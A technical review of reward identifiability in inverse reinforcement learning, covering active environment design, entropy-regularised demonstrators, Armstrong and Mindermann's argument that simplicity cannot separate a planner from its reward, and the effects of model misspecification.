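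Active selection often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert who wanders evenly through the squares it can reach shows that none of them is worth more than the others, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as useless. This inference relies on the assumed kind of randomness, since Amin and Singh's optimal demonstrator could also walk to one square and stay there when all the squares are worth the same.

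### Acting on what remains unknown

A learner that has used up its budget or tried every available environment may still have to act. The usual approach of picking one reward function that fits doesn't show how wrong the result might be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the answer that minimises the largest possible loss over all the remaining reward functions. They also report that loss, so the user can decide whether to collect more evidence.

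In their example, a learner wants to know how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving to another. On the scale of her rewards, the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence about her preferences, the reward functions that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the same set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner doesn't yet know which way of driving Alice prefers.

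Preparing for the worst case can make a learner too cautious, and the calculation is often hard. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the average of the remaining reward functions. This average depends on how the functions are weighted. If every reward function within fixed limits counts equally, some policies are optimal for a larger share of them than others, so the learner in effect treats those policies as more likely before it has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that make every policy equally likely beforehand. The same issue affects Amin and Singh's greedy rule, since ordinary volume also counts all reward functions equally. Their theorem allows other weights, but the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't help the learner choose them.

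## What happens if the demonstrator does not act optimally?

One wrong choice can make Amin and Singh's binary search produce a wrong estimate. If the demonstrator in the four-state example mistakenly stays in state 2 at the first offer, the estimate can never fall below 0.5, although the true value is 0.3. The later choices don't reveal the mistake, because a demonstrator who really valued the state at 0.5 could have made them too.

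A mistake in the tournament does more damage. If the demonstrator settles in state 3 instead of state 4 in the first experiment, the learner drops state 4 and ends up treating state 2 as the best. It then measures everything against state 2 and returns (0, 1, 0.67, 1) instead of the true rewards, (0, 0.3, 0.2, 1).

In any method that keeps only the reward functions consistent with every demonstration, one wrong demonstration can exclude the true reward for good.

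Repetition helps if the mistakes are random. If a demonstrator errs one time in ten, the majority answer from three independent tries is wrong only about 3% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, such as a preference for certainty that makes the demonstrator refuse good gambles every time. To correct for that, the learner has to know what form the error takes.

### Random errors of a known form

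Cao and colleagues assume a demonstrator whose choices are random but favour better actions. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ is a positive number, known to the learner, that sets how random the choices are. This behaviour is optimal for someone who also gets a bonus for varied choices, measured by entropy, so the demonstrator is called entropy-regularised. As λ approaches zero, the demonstrator's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary optimal demonstrator.

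This kind of randomness helps the learner because it shows how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal demonstrator shows only which action is best. At λ = 1, if the demonstrator chooses one action twice as often as another, the first is better by ln 2, or about 0.69.

One environment is still not enough. The rewards here can depend on the action as well as the state, and the learner can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent choice frequencies. This leaves n numbers free, one for the value of each state. For any values v that the learner cares to assume, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

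R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. A second environment supplies another equation of this form for the same R, and setting the two equal gives nk equations for 2n unknown state values. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

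can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. In other words, the two environments leave no ambiguity in common except an added constant. In that case, the two policies together determine the reward up to that constant.

If λ is known, the learner can also recover the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's learner can't, because λ provides a unit. A learner that uses λ = 1 when the true value is 2 will infer differences in reward that are half their true size.

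The condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test on a single matrix. For each action, they put I − γ₁T₁ next to I − γ₂T₂, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are independent. They generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the demonstrator's moves went astray, or just its discount factor, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

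If the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather, the reward can't be identified from any number of environments. The demonstrator has no influence over the weather, so its choices don't reveal how much it likes sunshine.

Failing to identify the reward needn't prevent good predictions. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in some environments produces an optimal policy in a new one if and only if watching the demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with changing wind, they observed four experts who faced different wind patterns. They did not identify the reward, but they could compute the optimal policy for a new pattern.

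Amin and Singh also concede that people do not follow this idealised model. Their results hold for a wider class of models of random behaviour, but they leave open whether any model in that class describes people better.

### An unknown planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without knowing how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. They call this mapping the planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy, and includes all of the demonstrator's biases and errors. They accept Amin and Singh's distinction between representational and experimental unidentifiability, but add a third category for the ambiguity that irrationality creates.

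Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. More data can't help, because the theorem holds even for a learner who knows the whole policy.

This matters for a learner that acts on what it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function remains possible under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

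Results like this are common in learning theory, where the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They then present three "degenerate" pairs that explain any policy:

- The demonstrator wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy regardless.
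- The demonstrator wants to do exactly what it does. It gets a reward of 1 for the action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The demonstrator wants to avoid doing what it does. The prescribed action has a reward of −1, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. A program that produces any fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.

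Every explanation of the behaviour also has a reverse. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is about as long. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit, so small differences in length could still favour one of them. But those differences depend on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is shorter to write in the programming language, which is not evidence about the person.

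Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the reasonable explanation, the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify how strong every bias is and when it occurs, and that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational. They add that nobody has found a simple way to derive such an explanation from behaviour.

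In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a referee called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

### A demonstrator who gets everything backwards

Neither Amin and Singh nor Armstrong and Mindermann discuss how the binary search would handle a reversed planner, which always minimises its reward, but the answer follows from combining their papers. Suppose such a demonstrator has the reward R = (2, 5, 4, 12). In the tournament, it chooses state 1 over state 2, state 3 over state 4, and then state 1 over state 3, so the learner concludes that state 1 is the best. Of the two first-round losers, the demonstrator chooses state 2 over state 4, so the learner concludes that state 4 is the worst.

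In the second stage, the demonstrator in state 2 compares a reward of 5 with a gamble that yields 12 with probability α and 2 otherwise. It prefers the lower expected reward and is indifferent at α = 0.3, so the learner gives state 2 a value of 0.7. State 3 gets 0.8 by the same reasoning. The algorithm returns (1, 0.7, 0.8, 0), which is one minus each entry of the true canonical form, (0, 0.3, 0.2, 1), and so ranks the states in reverse. An assistant that trusted this result would take the demonstrator to state 1, which has the lowest true reward.

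Observing more environments cannot reveal the mistake, because minimising R produces the same behaviour as maximising −R in every environment. The same problem arises with Cao and colleagues' random demonstrator, which favours better actions only because λ is assumed to be positive. A demonstrator that favoured worse actions to the same degree would look like one with the opposite reward.

Amin and Singh's set-up excludes some of the degenerate explanations, because it requires each state to have the same reward in every environment. (This is again an inference from the two papers.) It does not exclude the demonstrator who wants nothing, since a reward of zero everywhere meets this requirement and the planner paired with that reward can produce any policy in any environment. It also does not exclude the reversed explanation, because −R depends only on the state if R does.

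Amin and Singh's setting rules out the explanation that the demonstrator wants to do exactly what it does, along with the version in which it minimises the negative of that reward. Both need a reward that depends on the action and changes whenever a new wall makes the demonstrator turn left where it used to turn right. A learner could allow these explanations again by treating each combination of maze, square and last action as a separate state, but then nothing it learned in one maze would carry over to the next.

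Varied environments can also show that the demonstrator is not optimising anything. Suppose it settles in A when the choice is between A and B, in B when it is between B and C, and in C when it is between C and A. This is optimal only if R(A) ≥ R(B) ≥ R(C) ≥ R(A), so all three rewards must be equal. The demonstrator is therefore either indifferent or irrational. The tournament would miss this pattern because it saves experiments by eliminating the loser of each comparison, and so never makes the third comparison. A careful experimenter would therefore include some redundant tests, although these detect only inconsistent errors and would not reveal a demonstrator that consistently pursues the wrong thing.

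### Would the argument also undermine physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the simplicity argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as one in which the initial conditions are an empty void and a law states that everything we observe then happens. Kokotajlo argues that if simplicity can't rule out degenerate explanations of behaviour, it can't rule them out in physics either, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept.

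He also points to a gap in the argument for the conjecture. Showing that the reasonable explanation is complex isn't enough, because the behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy in some form, would then be slightly longer. Kokotajlo doubts that this is the case, but he thinks Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled it out.

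Armstrong replies that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. The equivalent for a person is predicting their behaviour in every situation, and simplicity can help with that. Dividing the behaviour into a planner and a reward is a further step that changes no prediction. He also argues that the reasonable explanation implies a detailed account of the person's biases, while the degenerate ones imply a trivial account. The reasonable one must therefore contain more information, unless there is a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one.

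Armstrong says that even without these arguments, simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R). Kokotajlo answers that one could insert a double negation into any theory, including a physical one. That is true, but both versions of a physical theory give the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which is used, whereas an assistant has to choose between promoting R and promoting −R. Kokotajlo's objection therefore weakens the case for the conjecture but doesn't solve the problem of the reversed explanation.

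### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The digits may have changed how much people valued the goods, or they may have distorted the bids, and the bids fit both explanations. Most people would choose the second because they assume that an arbitrary number has no bearing on what a box of chocolates is worth to someone.

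A learner could instead try to learn its model of the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical challenges.

### Working with an imperfect model

Any usable model of how people turn preferences into behaviour will be somewhat wrong. As Skalse and Abate point out, building a complete model would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward. For each of the standard models, including perfect optimality and two kinds of noisy optimality, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the demonstrator's real behaviour may depart from the model without causing such errors.

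A small error in the discount factor that a learner assumes can lead it to exclude the true reward. Suppose a demonstrator in a maze could reach y in 4 steps or x in 11, and goes to x. If its discount factor is 0.9, y is worth at most 0.9⁷, or 48%, of x. A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 will conclude that y is worth at most 21% of x. If y is actually worth 40% of x, the learner has excluded the true reward, even though the demonstrator acted optimally.

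The right experiment can avoid this error. The binary search does so because its answers are the same at every discount factor. A learner who can design environments can therefore protect itself against some errors in its model, though not against a reversed planner.

More generally, Villin and colleagues show that the guarantees for their method of choosing environments still hold if the expert does not behave as the model assumes, for instance because the learner has the wrong value for the expert's randomness. The guarantees then include an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, so a nearly optimal expert adds little error. But suboptimality is measured against the true reward, so the learner can't work out the size of this error from behaviour alone. For a reversed expert, the error could be so large that the guarantees are useless.

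Imperfect models can still be useful. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Rawat and Rust compare IRL with a branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Economists in this field often use the same formula for choice probabilities as Cao and colleagues, but they assume that people choose optimally and appear random only because the observer can't see all of their reasons. A driver who takes the slower road may have made a mistake or may want to pass a bakery. The formula fits both cases, but the driver would want to be corrected only if the choice was a mistake.

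The economists also try to infer people's beliefs along with their rewards and discount factors. False beliefs can mislead Amin and Singh's learner as badly as irrationality. Suppose a pessimistic demonstrator thinks the chance of reaching the best state is always half what it really is. In state 2, which it values at 0.3, it refuses every gamble whose real value is below 0.6. The learner therefore values state 2 at 0.6 instead of 0.3, and state 3 at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

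Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, judging by his confidence, that his hand is better. These two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could normally tell which one she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but only by assuming that she then acts on what she knows. The economic models that Rawat and Rust describe make the same assumption, so they can explain a bad choice by a false belief but not by a failure to act on a true one.
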